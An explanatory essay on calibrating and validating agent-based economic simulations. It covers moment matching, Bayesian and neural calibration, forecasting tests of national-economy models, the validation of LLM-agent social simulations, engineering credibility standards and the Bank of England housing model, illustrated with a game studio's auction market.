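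### Calibration in four steps

Even with perfect starting states, the studio may need parameters that no record contains, such as how many days sellers wait before cutting a price or how strongly buyers react to a bargain. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona divide the search for these values into four steps.

The modeller begins by sampling parameter values to try. Testing every combination of ten values per parameter takes 100 runs with two parameters and ten billion with ten. Random draws leave gaps and clusters, so modellers use schemes such as Latin hypercubes, which spread the trial points more evenly. If each run is slow, they use adaptive methods, which choose the next point based on earlier results. Some of these train a surrogate, a fast statistical approximation of the simulation that predicts how well untried values would do, and run the full simulation only for values with promising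 predictions.

The next step is to choose summary statistics, the few numbers that represent a long series. This choice determines which parameters can be estimated from the data, as the example of eager and reluctant ore buyers in the first section showed.

The modeller then defines a loss, as in the first section, and uses a selection rule to estimate the parameters from the losses. A frequentist takes the parameter values with the smallest loss, while a Bayesian keeps a range of values and gives more weight to those that fit better, which also shows how uncertain the estimates are.

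### The simulated method of moments

The most common version of this procedure is the simulated method of moments. A moment is strictly a statistic such as an average or a variance, but modellers use the word for almost any number they can compute from both real and simulated data. Let $\mathbf{m}^*$ be the list of real moments, $\mathbf{m}(\boldsymbol{\theta})$ the same moments from simulations with parameters $\boldsymbol{\theta}$, and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ the covariance matrix of the moments, which records how uncertain each one is and how their errors move together. The method chooses

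$$\hat{\boldsymbol{\theta}} = \arg\min_{\boldsymbol{\theta}} \big(\mathbf{m}(\boldsymbol{\theta}) - \mathbf{m}^*\big)^{\top} \boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1} \big(\mathbf{m}(\boldsymbol{\theta}) - \mathbf{m}^*\big)$$

If the errors are independent, this is the weighted sum of squares from the first section, with each weight equal to one over the square of that moment's uncertainty.

Take a game in which players spend 10 coins a day on average, with a standard deviation of 30, because most spend almost nothing and a few spend a great deal. The studio has a sample of players, so the mean has an uncertainty of 1 and the standard deviation an uncertainty of 4. Candidate A gives a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 8. Candidate B gives 12 and 28. A studio that matches only the mean picks A, which is exactly right. With both moments, the losses are

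$$L_A = \left(\frac{10-10}{1}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{8-30}{4}\right)^2 = 0 + 30.25 = 30.25$$

$$L_B = \left(\frac{12-10}{1}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{28-30}{4}\right)^2 = 4 + 0.25 = 4.25$$

and B wins easily. Candidate A describes a game in which nearly everyone spends a moderate amount, so it has the right total made up of the wrong players. If both errors follow a bell curve, a correct model would have a loss above 5.99 only one time in twenty, so the data do not rule out B. They do rule out A, since a correct model would produce a loss of 30.25 less than once in a million samples.

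The weights matter when candidates are closer. Suppose candidate C gives a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 26. Without weights, C fits worse than B, because its squared gaps add up to 16 and B's add up to 8. With weights, C fits much better, with a loss of 1 against B's 4.25, because 4 coins is an ordinary sampling error for the standard deviation, while 2 coins is a large one for the mean. The two sampling errors may also be correlated, since a sample that happens to include one more heavy spender will have both a higher mean and a higher standard deviation. B's mean is too high and its standard deviation too low, which is less likely when the errors are positively correlated, so a correlation of 0.5 raises its loss from 4.25 to 7.

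Nothing in the method tells the studio which moments to include. Platt calls the choice entirely arbitrary, and the example shows how much can depend on it. Indirect inference is a related method that replaces the moments with the parameters of a simple auxiliary model. One candidate is the first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1):

$$x_t = a + b\,x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $x_t$ might be the change in the ore price this week and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. The studio fits this equation to the real series and to each simulated series, then looks for the simulation whose $a$ and $b$ come closest to the real ones. But someone still has to choose the auxiliary model, and that choice is arbitrary too.

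A moment also has to converge as the simulation runs longer. The real economy has run only once, so a modeller usually compares one real history with averages over many simulated ones. The comparison is sound if the average over one long history equals the average over many histories, a property called ergodicity. Some quantities lack this property, such as the total number of coins in a growing game, which has no long-run average, although its monthly growth rate may have one. Even a well-chosen moment can converge too slowly. *Time is limited on the road to asymptopia* (Schwartz and Kirstein, 2022) ran repeated simulations of two well-known stock market models and found that most moments took infeasibly long to converge. It recommends studying convergence before calibrating, and using the results to decide between a few long runs and many short ones.

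### Bayesian methods that need no likelihood

A Bayesian modeller starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what is plausible before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior:

$$p(\boldsymbol{\theta} \mid x) \propto p(x \mid \boldsymbol{\theta})\, p(\boldsymbol{\theta})$$

The term $p(x \mid \boldsymbol{\theta})$ is the likelihood, the probability that a model with parameters $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ would produce the observed data $x$. For an AR(1) model, it has a simple formula. For an agent-based model, calculating it would mean adding up the probabilities of every sequence of individual decisions that could have led to the observed prices, which is infeasible in all but a few simple cases. Several methods avoid this calculation and only require running the simulation.

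In the simplest form of approximate Bayesian computation, the studio draws a waiting time for sellers from the prior, say between 1 and 14 days, and runs the simulation. It keeps the draw if the simulated moments fall within a set distance of the real ones and otherwise rejects it. After many thousands of draws, the kept values approximate the posterior. The data are informative about sellers' patience if these values cluster around, say, three days, but not if they still range from 1 to 14. The studio throws away nearly all of its runs, and the result still depends on the choice of moments.

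Grazzini and colleagues proposed another method in 2017. They run the model at given parameter values, smooth the simulated values into a density curve, and multiply the curve's heights at the real observations to get an approximate likelihood. This method needs no moments, but it ignores the order of the observations, so an ore price that climbs steadily from 100 to 200 gets the same likelihood as the same prices shuffled.

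Neural posterior estimation skips the likelihood. Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, use it to calibrate a model of national economies. The modeller draws $N$ sets of parameters from the prior and simulates data from each, which gives pairs $(\boldsymbol{\theta}^{(i)}, x^{(i)})$. A neural network $q_\phi$ then learns to work backwards, from data to a distribution over parameters, by minimising

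$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q_\phi\big(\boldsymbol{\theta}^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)}\big)$$

The loss is small when the network gives a high probability to the parameters that produced each simulated data set. After training, the modeller feeds in the real data and the network outputs the posterior. A related method, neural ratio estimation, trains a network to estimate how many times more probable the data are under particular parameters than on average over the prior. Multiplying the prior by this ratio gives the posterior.

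Both networks learn only from simulations. If the real data look like nothing the model ever produced, the network will still output a distribution, which may be narrow but meaningless. Researchers also still have to choose which statistics to use. Wiese and colleagues calibrated to the average growth rates of output, inflation, household consumption, government consumption and investment. Averages alone can hide large differences, as they did with candidates A and B.

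### Which method recovers the right answer

With real data nobody knows the true parameters, so a close fit does not show that a calibration method works. Platt therefore generated artificial data from models with known parameters and checked which methods recovered them. He compared the Bayesian method of Grazzini and colleagues with three others, the simulated method of moments and two newer measures of distance between series, and ran each of those three with two search algorithms.

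| Test, with true values | Bayesian estimate | Simulated moments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AR(1) model, $b = 0.7$ | 0.667 | 0.657 to 0.659 |
| Random walk that changes at step 700 | 732 | 741 to 742 |
| Volatility before and after the change, 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.17 and 0.28 | 1 and 1 |

In the last test, the simulated method of moments returned the highest values Platt allowed. The method computes its statistics over the whole series, mixing the calm period with the volatile one. A studio that calibrated on six months of logs with a major expansion in the middle would have the same problem.

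Platt compared estimation methods on four simple models with seven sets of unknown parameters, and the Bayesian estimate came closest to the true values in five of the seven. Platt thinks the winning method in one of the other two had a lucky starting point. None of the four models would count as agent-based under the definition used by Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, who expressly exclude the most complicated one, the Brock and Hommes asset-pricing model. Platt also tried the Bayesian method on a model of the British housing market with about 100 parameters. When four parameters were unknown, it recovered them reasonably well. When nineteen were unknown, it recovered eleven, and five of the other eight estimates were off by more than 35% of the range he had searched.

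The comparison mentioned in the first section, which found no clear winner across 41 models, is a 2021 study by Ernesto Carrella. Its result can be reconciled with Platt's tests, which favour a particular Bayesian method on a handful of mostly simple models, because a larger and more varied collection gives other methods more chances to win. A studio should repeat Platt's test on its own model. It can simulate six months of play with a known waiting time and see which calibration methods recover that time from the output. If none does, the studio should collect other statistics before it looks at the real logs.

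Later work has mostly improved the Bayesian methods. In *Bayesian Estimation of Economic Simulation Models Using Neural Networks* (2019), Platt took the order of events back into account by training a neural network to predict the distribution of each value from the previous three. The resulting estimates were consistently more accurate than those from the method of Grazzini and colleagues. Wiese and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Dyer and colleagues in which neural methods were far faster and more accurate than the alternatives in use.

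Another line of work speeds up the search. *BeforeIT.jl* (Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues, 2025) presents free software, hosted by the Bank of Italy, that runs the Austrian model of Poledna and colleagues. To find out which way to move a parameter, a modeller can nudge it, rerun the model and compare the results, which takes about a minute for 1,000 parameters. Automatic differentiation instead calculates the effect of every parameter in one pass through the program, and the time barely grows with their number. It also copes better with jumps in agent-based models. Firms hire whole workers, so a tiny change in a parameter may do nothing or may add a job, and when it adds one, the slope estimated by nudging is too steep. Automatic differentiation ignores these jumps, which can bias its estimates slightly.

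Meligrana and colleagues tested this by searching for the parameters that would make simulated Austrian output grow fastest. Over four quarters, the automatic method reached growth of about 150%, and nudging reached between 40% and 73%. The exercise tests only the search, but it also shows that the same program can produce absurd economies when its parameters don't have to fit the data.

### The record in Austria

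Poledna and colleagues built the first agent-based model to compete with standard methods at forecasting a national economy. It simulates Austria at full scale, with about 4.7 million economically active people, 4.1 million inactive ones, and firms in 62 industries. Nearly every parameter comes from official statistics or accounting identities. The income tax rate, for instance, is total income tax divided by total income, about 21%, and it applies to everyone, although Austria's real tax is progressive. Households in the model spend about 94% of their income on consumption. Because the model represents individuals fairly crudely, it is a good test of the view that the totals matter most.

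They started the model in each of 39 quarters from 2010 to 2019, ran it 500 times from each start, and compared the average with what happened up to three years later. The measure of error was the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. They compared it with four other models:

- The AR(1) model predicts each series from its own last value.
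- A vector autoregression, VAR(1), predicts several series at once, each from the last values of all of them.
- A vector error correction model, VECM, also uses the tendency of some series to move together in the long run.
- A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model, DSGE, is the kind of equilibrium model that central banks use.

The table gives the errors for GDP, roughly in percent. The errors for the last three models are calculated from the percentage differences that Poledna and colleagues report.

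| Quarters ahead | AR(1) | VAR(1) | VECM | DSGE | Agent-based |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 1.26 | 1.78 | 0.77 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| 12 | 2.89 | 5.83 | 2.06 | 2.78 | 2.97 |

How accurate the agent-based model looks depends heavily on the benchmark. Three years ahead, its error is 49% smaller than the VAR's and about 3% larger than the AR(1)'s. The VECM, a purely statistical model, forecast GDP better at every horizon. Most of the differences are not statistically significant, partly because forecasts from neighbouring quarters overlap, so the 39 starting dates provide far fewer than 39 independent tests. The agent-based model can fairly be called competitive, but a ministry that wanted only a GDP figure would have done as well with a one-equation model like the AR(1).

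The close match with the AR(1) model may not be a coincidence, because building a benchmark into the agents should make the totals behave rather like the benchmark. The agents in Poledna's model form their expectations of growth and inflation with AR(1) rules, and exports, imports and government spending also follow AR(1) processes. For inflation, the errors of the two models never differ by more than 1.5%.

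A second experiment gave the models the true future path of exports, imports and government consumption, except that the DSGE model received only exports and imports. The agent-based model's error three years ahead fell from 2.97 to about 1.26, so more than half of it came from outside the simulated economy. These three items are components of GDP, so the models already had part of what they were forecasting. But the experiment separates errors in a model's own rules from errors in predicting outside conditions, which a single forecast combines. A studio could do the same by giving its simulation the real number of players who logged in each day. If the forecast ore price then matches the real one, the trading rules may be fine and the studio may only need better predictions of player numbers.

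### Later models

The Bank of Canada's economic projections have relied mainly on two large models, ToTEM and LENS. According to the Bank's summary of *CANVAS*, it is hard to build detailed differences among households and firms, or realistic behaviour, into these models. *CANVAS* (Hommes, He and colleagues, 2022) adapts the Austrian model to Canada and changes how firms set prices, so that each responds to demand for its own goods. In tests, its forecasts were competitive with those of a VAR and ToTEM.

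Wiese and colleagues added a housing market, several banks and more varied households, and calibrated seven behavioural parameters instead of taking every parameter from statistics. They then made forecasts for 38 countries from 20 starting quarters between 2013 and 2017. The figures show how much smaller or larger their typical error was than an AR(1) model's.

| Error relative to AR(1) | GDP, 1 year ahead | GDP, 3 years ahead | Investment, 3 years ahead |
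| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poledna's model, run for 38 countries | 9% larger | 10% larger | 31% smaller |
| Wiese's model, neural posterior estimation | 43% smaller | 62% smaller | 58% smaller |

These are the best published results for an agent-based model of a national economy against a simple benchmark. Over all five series and all starting quarters, the new model beat Poledna's in 33 of the 38 countries. Three cautions apply. Wiese and colleagues measure the error of each run and take the median, whereas Poledna and colleagues average 500 runs before measuring the error, so the newer test favours models whose runs vary little. Wiese and colleagues also chose the seven parameters that seemed to improve forecasts the most, and if they used data from 2013 onward to choose them, the model was partly fitted to the years it was tested on. On Bayes factors, which measure the relative probability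 each model gave the data before any fitting, their model did better in only about 65% of comparisons with Poledna's. They think the prior they used for this test put their model at a disadvantage.

The calibration also removed some of the detail about individual firms. Three of the seven parameters were switches, and all three came out as zero in all 38 countries. One let a firm's own growth affect its forecast of demand, and the other two let its own demand and costs affect its prices, as in CANVAS. The calibration used only national averages, in which one firm's price rise and another's price cut can cancel out, so it could hardly have detected rules that matter to individual firms. Deleting these rules makes sense if the forecasts are the test, but a studio that cares which crafters a tax drives out would be unwise to do so on this evidence.

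Meligrana and colleagues ran a variant of Poledna's model, in which expectations follow growth rates, for many EU countries from 2010 to 2019 and compared its year-ahead forecasts with those of an autoregressive model. The autoregressive model tended to do better on GDP and inflation in many of the countries, while the agent-based model did notably better on investment in several, such as the Netherlands and Bulgaria. Wiese and colleagues found the same pattern running Poledna's model themselves, which makes it more believable. In Poledna's own tests on Austria, however, the model's investment forecasts were no better than those of an AR(1) model.

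At the other extreme, the most recent attempt, *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026), simulates about 2,000 workers and uses almost no data apart from one input-output table, which records what each of 64 industries buys from every other. It estimates no parameters. Firms start up where they see unmet demand, close when their wealth turns negative, and change their prices by half a percent at a time. Once the simulated economy has settled into a state consistent with the table, it runs freely for a year, and its growth is the forecast for the next real year. For Austria from 2011 to 2019, the average error was 1.22 percentage points, and in the five years that Jaraiz counts as free of crisis it was 0.42. The best professional forecaster, the Austrian institute WIFO, has an error of 0.48. The 1.22 figure is the fairer one, because a forecaster does not know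 at the start of a year whether it will contain a crisis.

The same program forecast growth 3.7 percentage points too high on average in Germany and 2.76 points too high in France. Germany grew by less than 2% a year in this period, so a forecast of no growth would have been closer. Jaraiz blames a feedback from household wealth to spending, along with Germany's dependence on exports. The program did well on Austria and Sweden, so testing it only on those two countries would have missed these errors.

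Most of these forecasts are about the past. Poledna and colleagues used final, revised statistics, and Austria's input-output tables appear four or five years late, so nobody could have run their model in 2012 with the same data. A forecast made before the outcome is known is a much harder test. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona report that Pichler and colleagues made one such forecast, predicting the size of Britain's recession in the second quarter of 2020 before the official figures came out. Their forecast was more accurate than those of most public and private institutions. However, it covered one country in one very unusual quarter, and Pichler and colleagues had detailed information on which industries the government had closed.

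A game studio is better placed to run such tests than a statistical office, because its logs are complete within the day and need no later revision. On the first of the month, it can record the ore price forecasts of its agent-based model and an AR(1) model, then compare both with the real price on the last day. One server yields twelve such tests a year. If the game runs on twenty servers, each with its own market, the studio can calibrate on some and forecast the rest, as Wiese and colleagues did with 38 countries. The servers would not be fully independent, since they all receive the same updates, but a model that forecasts well on only one of them would be quick to spot.

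## Judging a simulation by the use it is put to

A model could forecast the ore price well on all twenty servers and still be useless for predicting which crafters a tax would drive out. Wiese and colleagues' model has this kind of limit because its calibration switched off the rules specific to each firm. Some modellers conclude that nobody can say whether a model is valid without knowing what it is for.

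### Why no model is valid for everything

Every model leaves things out, and there is no way to tell which omissions matter without knowing the model's purpose. Schelling's segregation model has no house prices, landlords or banks. It doesn't need them to show that mild preferences can be enough to segregate a town, but a researcher explaining why a particular American city is segregated probably needs all of them. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, point out that the model also leaves out structural racism and red-lining, the practice of refusing loans in black neighbourhoods.

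The simulation researcher Robert Sargent uses the term operational validity for the alternative. On his definition, which Larooij and Törnberg quote, a model has it when its output "has the accuracy required for the model's intended purpose" over the range of conditions in which people mean to use it. A studio could make this exact by naming a quantity $Q$, such as weekly auction sales, a set of conditions $D$, such as tax rates from 1% to 3% in weeks without an expansion, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The model is then adequate if

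$$\Pr\big(\,|Q_{\text{sim}}(c) - Q_{\text{real}}(c)| \le \varepsilon\,\big) \ge 0.95 \quad \text{for every condition } c \text{ in } D$$

The tolerance depends on the decision the simulation is used for. If a 5% error in sales would not change what the studio does, that error is acceptable. The forecasting contests with AR(1) models only rank one model against another, so a model can beat the AR(1) by a wide margin and still be too inaccurate for the decision, or lose to it and be accurate enough.

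Operational validity also settles part of the disagreement between Xu and colleagues, who start from individual players, and Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, who start from totals. If the studio wants to predict how many coins a tax will destroy, the simulation has to get total sales right. Predicting which players will quit requires it to reproduce the behaviour of different groups of players, and an accurate price index won't help much with that.

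Calls for such tests are older than agent-based economics. In 1967 Thomas Naylor and J. M. Finger proposed that modellers write down their assumptions, check them against data where they can, and then compare how the model and the real system turn inputs into outputs. They considered a simulation "void of meaning" without proper validation. For the auction tax, the studio would write down its assumption that sellers pass the tax on to buyers, check the logs for what sellers did when their costs rose in the past, and then compare simulated prices with real ones.

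Forty years later, Paul Windrum, Giorgio Fagiolo and Alessio Moneta found that agent-based economists were still far from this. Modellers often gave their agents whatever rules seemed sensible, with no clear link to data or established theory. They also tailored each model so closely to its topic that the models were hard to compare.

### What modellers test in practice

Larooij and Törnberg wanted to know whether language-model agents had improved matters. On 27 March 2025 they searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and got 209 hits. They screened the titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, and checked the reference lists of those they kept. They included only studies that aim to reproduce human social behaviour and in which several agents affect one another, which left 35, many of them preprints. One person classified all the studies, and no second reader checked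 the borderline cases.

The studies used five kinds of validation. The counts show how many studies used each kind as a main test and how many used it as supporting evidence. The main-test counts add up to 41, which is more than the number of studies, because some studies had more than one main test.

| Kind of validation | What the modeller does | Main test | Supporting test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
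| Known social patterns | Looks for effects that earlier research has described, such as echo chambers | 14 | 6 |
| Human or human-like judgement | Asks experts, crowd-workers or a language model whether the behaviour is believable | 12 | 2 |
| Human-generated data | Measures the gap between simulated and real behaviour | 12 | 4 |
| Other models | Compares the output with that of an earlier simulation | 2 | 5 |
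| Internal consistency | Varies prompts or parameters and checks that results stay coherent | 1 | 3 |

About half of the studies included some objective comparison with outside evidence, an improvement on older agent-based models, but 15 of the 35 relied on subjective tests alone.

The most common test, a search for known patterns, is risky with language models because the research that described those patterns is probably in their training text. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2025) used this test in *SimCity*, which simulates a city where language models make the decisions of households, firms, a government and a central bank. They checked the simulation against six regularities from the economics literature, including Okun's law, which links faster growth to lower unemployment, and Engel's law, by which richer households spend a smaller share of their income on food. It showed all six, more than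 any of the four earlier simulators in the comparison, though some of those had only one kind of good and so could not show Engel's law.

Passing this checklist is evidence that the simulated city is not chaotic. But Feng and colleagues also want to study shocks that older models handle badly, and for that purpose the size of a response matters as much as its direction. A simulated economy can follow Okun's law even if a shock raises unemployment twice as much as it would in a real city.

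Larooij and Törnberg cite research showing that untrained people struggle to tell AI-generated text from human text, so approval from untrained judges is weak evidence that an agent behaves like a person. A test can become circular when a language model is the judge. The consistency test for MMOAgent is circular because GPT-4 wrote the players' profiles and then rated how well the agents followed them.

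Comparison with an earlier simulation is only as good as the evidence for that simulation. Larooij and Törnberg regard internal consistency as a check that the program works as intended. This check is useful, but it is not evidence about real people. Human-generated data are the most useful of the five. For example, Liu and colleagues gave agents part of real Amazon users' purchase histories and compared the agents' later choices with the rest.

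A simulation can match real data that has little to do with the question it is meant to answer. Suppose researchers want to know how a recommendation algorithm changes arguments on social media. Their agents' posts might resemble real posts in style, but the algorithm works by changing what people see and share, so Larooij and Törnberg would want tests of sharing, reactions to exposure, or the forming of ties. They judge validation by whether the test concerns the mechanism or outcome the model is meant to inform, whether the evidence comes from human data or from experimental benchmarks fixed in advance, and whether the results hold over several runs and, where feasible, some changes of parameters.

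Few of the studies did well by this standard. Most relied on a single run, although language models give different answers to the same prompt. Cost is one reason. Larooij and Törnberg priced a simulation of 100 agents, each making ten short calls to a language model per step for 100 steps, at about $5 with a cheap model in June 2025. Trying ten values for each of two parameters, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000. With the more capable GPT-4.1, a run costs about $100, so the same 1,000 runs cost $100,000, though Larooij and Törnberg give the figure as half a million. A studio that trains a small model on its own logs, as Zhang and colleagues did, can probably afford many more runs.

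### Useful within limits

Larooij and Törnberg are pessimistic about language-model agents. A simple model like Schelling's helps people understand a mechanism because they can follow every step, and a model full of data can be useful because it matches reality. They fear simulations with language models are too opaque to help people understand a mechanism and too loosely tied to data to be useful as a match to reality. They do think such simulations could be good for trying out ideas at an early stage.

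Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that researchers should neither embrace nor reject these simulations as a whole, and should limit their claims to what their tests can support. They distinguish between qualitative claims about a group, quantitative ones, and claims about what particular individuals do. For the studio, these might be that some traders will leave the auction, that 12% of them will, and that a particular herb seller will.

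In one guessing game, each player picks a number, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. People's guesses cluster at 33, 50 and 66. GPT-4's guesses peaked at the same numbers, but far fewer fell elsewhere. A researcher could use the simulation to find where guesses cluster, but not to estimate what share of people choose other numbers. Wu and colleagues think a simulation like this one, with the right average but too little variety, can still support qualitative claims about groups. If the average is also wrong, they consider its usefulness seriously compromised.

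They also reviewed 21 studies that were highly cited or came from leading AI conferences. Fourteen compared their results with some human baseline. All fourteen checked the average, but only nine checked the variety of behaviour, and seven of those found less variety than among people. Most researchers were careful about their claims, and 18 of the 21 studies made only qualitative statements about groups. Researchers did at least some sensitivity analysis in 20 of the studies, a better result than Larooij and Törnberg report. Part of the difference must come from the choice of papers. Researchers can also try several prompts but run the simulation only once with each, which tests the effect of wording but not of chance.

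Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, see value in using language models for exploration, for generating hypotheses, and for interactive simulations such as serious games, which people play to learn something. They have doubts about using them for explanation and prediction, because a language model learns to produce plausible text, not to represent causes.

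A studio could follow this advice by asking language-model agents for ways to avoid the auction tax, then searching its logs for each one. A bad suggestion would waste an hour, but an omission would be harder to notice. AI companies train their models to be helpful and harmless, and Taillandier and colleagues warn that such models may avoid hostile or antisocial behaviour even where it would be realistic. Agents that are reluctant to cheat would leave out the schemes the studio most needs to hear about. The studio could test for this by asking the agents about an older fee and counting how many of the dodges players used appear in the answers.

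A modeller whose simulation forecasts prices badly can say afterwards that it was meant only for exploration, to suggest ideas. Operational validity is therefore a strict test only if someone writes down the purpose and the required accuracy before seeing the results. Several formal procedures are designed to make people do this.

### Matching the evidence to the risk

In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for computer models of medical devices. An engineer who uses it starts with a question, such as whether the metal frame of a new heart valve will crack under years of beating. The engineer then describes the context of use, which means exactly what the model will contribute and what other evidence there will be. Next, the engineer rates the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how much harm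 a wrong decision could do. The risk is high if the simulation is the only evidence that the frame will last, and lower if the company will also test real frames in a laboratory.

The engineer sets a goal for each credibility factor in proportion to the rated risk, then presents evidence of having met it. The factors include whether the code solves its equations correctly, how good the input data are, how closely the output matches a physical test, and how similar that test is to the situation the model will be used for, since a close match with an irrelevant test adds little credibility.

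NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, dates from 2008 and grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. A piece of foam had hit the shuttle's wing during launch, and while the crew were in orbit, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage to the heat-shield tiles. The foam was hundreds of times larger than the objects in the tests the program was based on. Crater predicted deep damage, but the engineers discounted the prediction because the program usually overestimated the damage from small objects. They had no evidence of how it performed on large ones, so in Sargent's terms they were using it outside the domain in which it had any validity.

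Under the NASA standard, engineers first judge how critical a model is, again from its influence and the consequences of error. They then score it from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including verification, validation, the origin of the input data, the uncertainty of the results and the model's record in earlier use. They report the scores to the decision-maker with the results, and must include a warning if anyone has used the model beyond its tested limits.

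Agent-based models of economies resemble the work of government analysts, who in Britain follow the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025). Analysts have to show that their work meets its specification (verification) and suits its intended use (validation). A program could calculate the tax on every sale correctly and still be the wrong tool for predicting whether people will keep selling.

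The amount of checking needed depends on how likely an error is and how much damage it would do. Analysts can seldom change the damage, so they make errors less likely through more tests or an outside review. New methods need more checking than familiar ones, and work that forms only a small part of the evidence needs less. If the risk remains high and further checks are impossible, the department should consider dropping the analysis. If it goes ahead anyway, the person who commissioned the work should fully understand the risk.

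Under the guidance, a commissioner asks the question, an analyst does the work, an assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checking was sufficient. One person may hold more than one role on a small job, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. Analysts are supposed to keep a log of assumptions that records the likely effect and reliability of each one, who made it and who agreed to it. The 2025 edition adds advice on black-box models, whose inner workings people cannot easily inspect. These would include language-model agents. The same risk assessment applies to black-box models, although it may be harder to find people who can carry it out.

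### Writing the model down

Other people cannot judge a simulation this way unless they can tell what the model does. Larooij and Törnberg note that attempts to replicate older agent-based models almost never succeeded, and that some published findings turned out to be the result of software bugs.

In 2006, Volker Grimm and other ecologists introduced ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details), a standard format for describing agent-based models. The modeller states the model's purpose and, since a revision in 2020, the patterns it must reproduce to be fit for that purpose. The modeller then describes the agents and their variables, the order of events within each step, the starting state, the input data, and each part of the program in enough detail for someone else to rebuild it. The order of events can matter more than it seems. If simulated sellers cut their prices before buyers arrive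 each day, ore will sell sooner and more cheaply than if they cut them afterwards.

Simulations that use language-model agents are harder to repeat, since the modeller also has to record the exact prompts and model version. Wu and colleagues cite work by Bisbee and others in which simulated survey answers from April 2023 differed from those produced in July. A company can also withdraw an old model, and then nobody can repeat the simulation.

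A modeller can describe a bad model well in the ODD format. TRACE, which Grimm and others developed for models that support environmental decisions, is a format for presenting the evidence for a model. In a TRACE document, the modeller explains the problem, the quality of the data, the reasons for the main assumptions, the checks on the code and how sensitive the results are to each parameter. The modeller also has to report the model's fit to the data used to build it separately from its fit to other data. The studio would therefore report its fit for April separately from its fit for June.

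### The Bank of England's housing model

In October 2014 the Bank of England limited risky mortgages by requiring that no more than 15% of a lender's new mortgages be for 4.5 times the borrower's income or more. Two years later, in *Macroprudential policy in an agent-based model of the UK housing market*, Baptista, Farmer and colleagues (2016) used a simulation to study macroprudential rules like this one, which are meant to keep the financial system as a whole safe. The Bank's researchers built the model with colleagues from Oxford. INET Oxford, one of the institutes involved, describes it as one of the first agent-based models to support a central bank's work.

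Baptista and colleagues say they wanted to know how lending rules affect booms and busts over the long run, and how the effects differ between renters, first-time buyers, owners and landlords. They did not try to reproduce the housing market of any particular year or to forecast prices, so the tests of the Austrian model would be wrong for their model.

The model has 10,000 households, each representing about 2,700 real ones, plus one bank and a central bank. Every month the households age, earn, spend, and decide whether to rent, buy or sell. An auction matches buyers with homes. Some of the better-off households have a trait that makes them want to buy homes to let, so about 4% of all households are landlords.

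Baptista and colleagues took as many parameters as they could directly from records.

| What the records determined | Source |
| --- | --- |
| Income at each age | Living Costs and Food Survey |
| Savings at each level of income | Wealth and Assets Survey |
| Death rates | Official life tables |
| How often owners move, on average every 11 years | English Housing Survey |
| Size of buyers' deposits | The financial regulator's records of individual mortgages |
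| Asking prices, and how often sellers cut them | Listings from the property website Zoopla |
| Length of tenancies, 12 to 24 months | A survey of letting agents |

They matched whole distributions where possible, not just averages. They found, for example, that an unsold home has about a 6% chance of a price cut each month. The game studio would look for the same sort of figure in its logs of unsold ore.

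The mortgage data cover only regulated loans, which leaves out most loans to landlords, so Baptista and colleagues assumed a plausible spread of landlords' deposits. Where they had no suitable data, they adjusted parameters until the model's averages came close to nine indicators that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee uses to watch the housing market. They consider this method worse because it is approximate and relies partly on the modeller's intuition. In Platt's trial, calibration recovered only eleven of nineteen unknown parameters of a British housing model, which suggests that they were right to avoid this method where they could.

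The most important parameter sets how strongly households' expectations follow past house prices. They expect prices to rise half as fast as they did over the past year. There is evidence that people do look to last year's growth, but the value of one half was a suggestion from the economist John Muellbauer. When Baptista and colleagues set expected growth to zero, the booms and busts that the lending rule is supposed to dampen almost disappeared, so the cycle depends on a number that came from an expert's advice.

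Baptista and colleagues compared nine indicators from the finished model with historical figures. Most were in line, and they put the exceptions down to differences in definition, such as how they calculate income. In the model, an extra 1% of credit growth went with about 0.13% of house-price growth, compared with 0.2% in a study of the United States. When they raised incomes, the supply of credit or the number of homes, the indicators moved in the directions economists would expect. They also compared the sizes of simulated mortgages, relative to incomes and house prices, with those in the regulator's records.

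The match with the nine indicators is weak evidence, because the same averages helped set the parameters. The comparison of loans with incomes is the most relevant to the purpose, because a loan-to-income limit cuts off the top of that distribution. Even this is not a test on held-out data, because the deposits had already come from the regulator's records.

Baptista and colleagues then simulated an illustrative limit of 3.5 times income, stricter than the Bank's real limit of 4.5, with 15% of new mortgages exempt. Many borrowers ended up just below 3.5. The standard deviation of house-price growth fell from 1.21 to 1.09, or by about 10%. The limit also had a side effect that a regulator looking only at house prices would have missed. Average lending to landlords rose by 7.7%, since the rule did not apply to them and they bought some of the homes that other buyers could no longer afford.

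They conclude that the limit dampens the cycle, and their tests support that direction of effect fairly well. To rely on the 10% figure, the Bank would need more evidence. It could simulate the real limit of 4.5 and compare the results with the mortgages lenders granted after October 2014. It would also need to know whether the effect holds under different values for expected price growth.

The model is useless for estimating how many families a lending limit would save from losing their homes, which a regulator might well want to know. When a simulated household cannot pay its mortgage or rent, the program gives it the money, because Baptista and colleagues were not trying to model bankruptcy. They also left out unemployment. These omissions may be tolerable in a study of ordinary price cycles, although forced sales can deepen a real slump.

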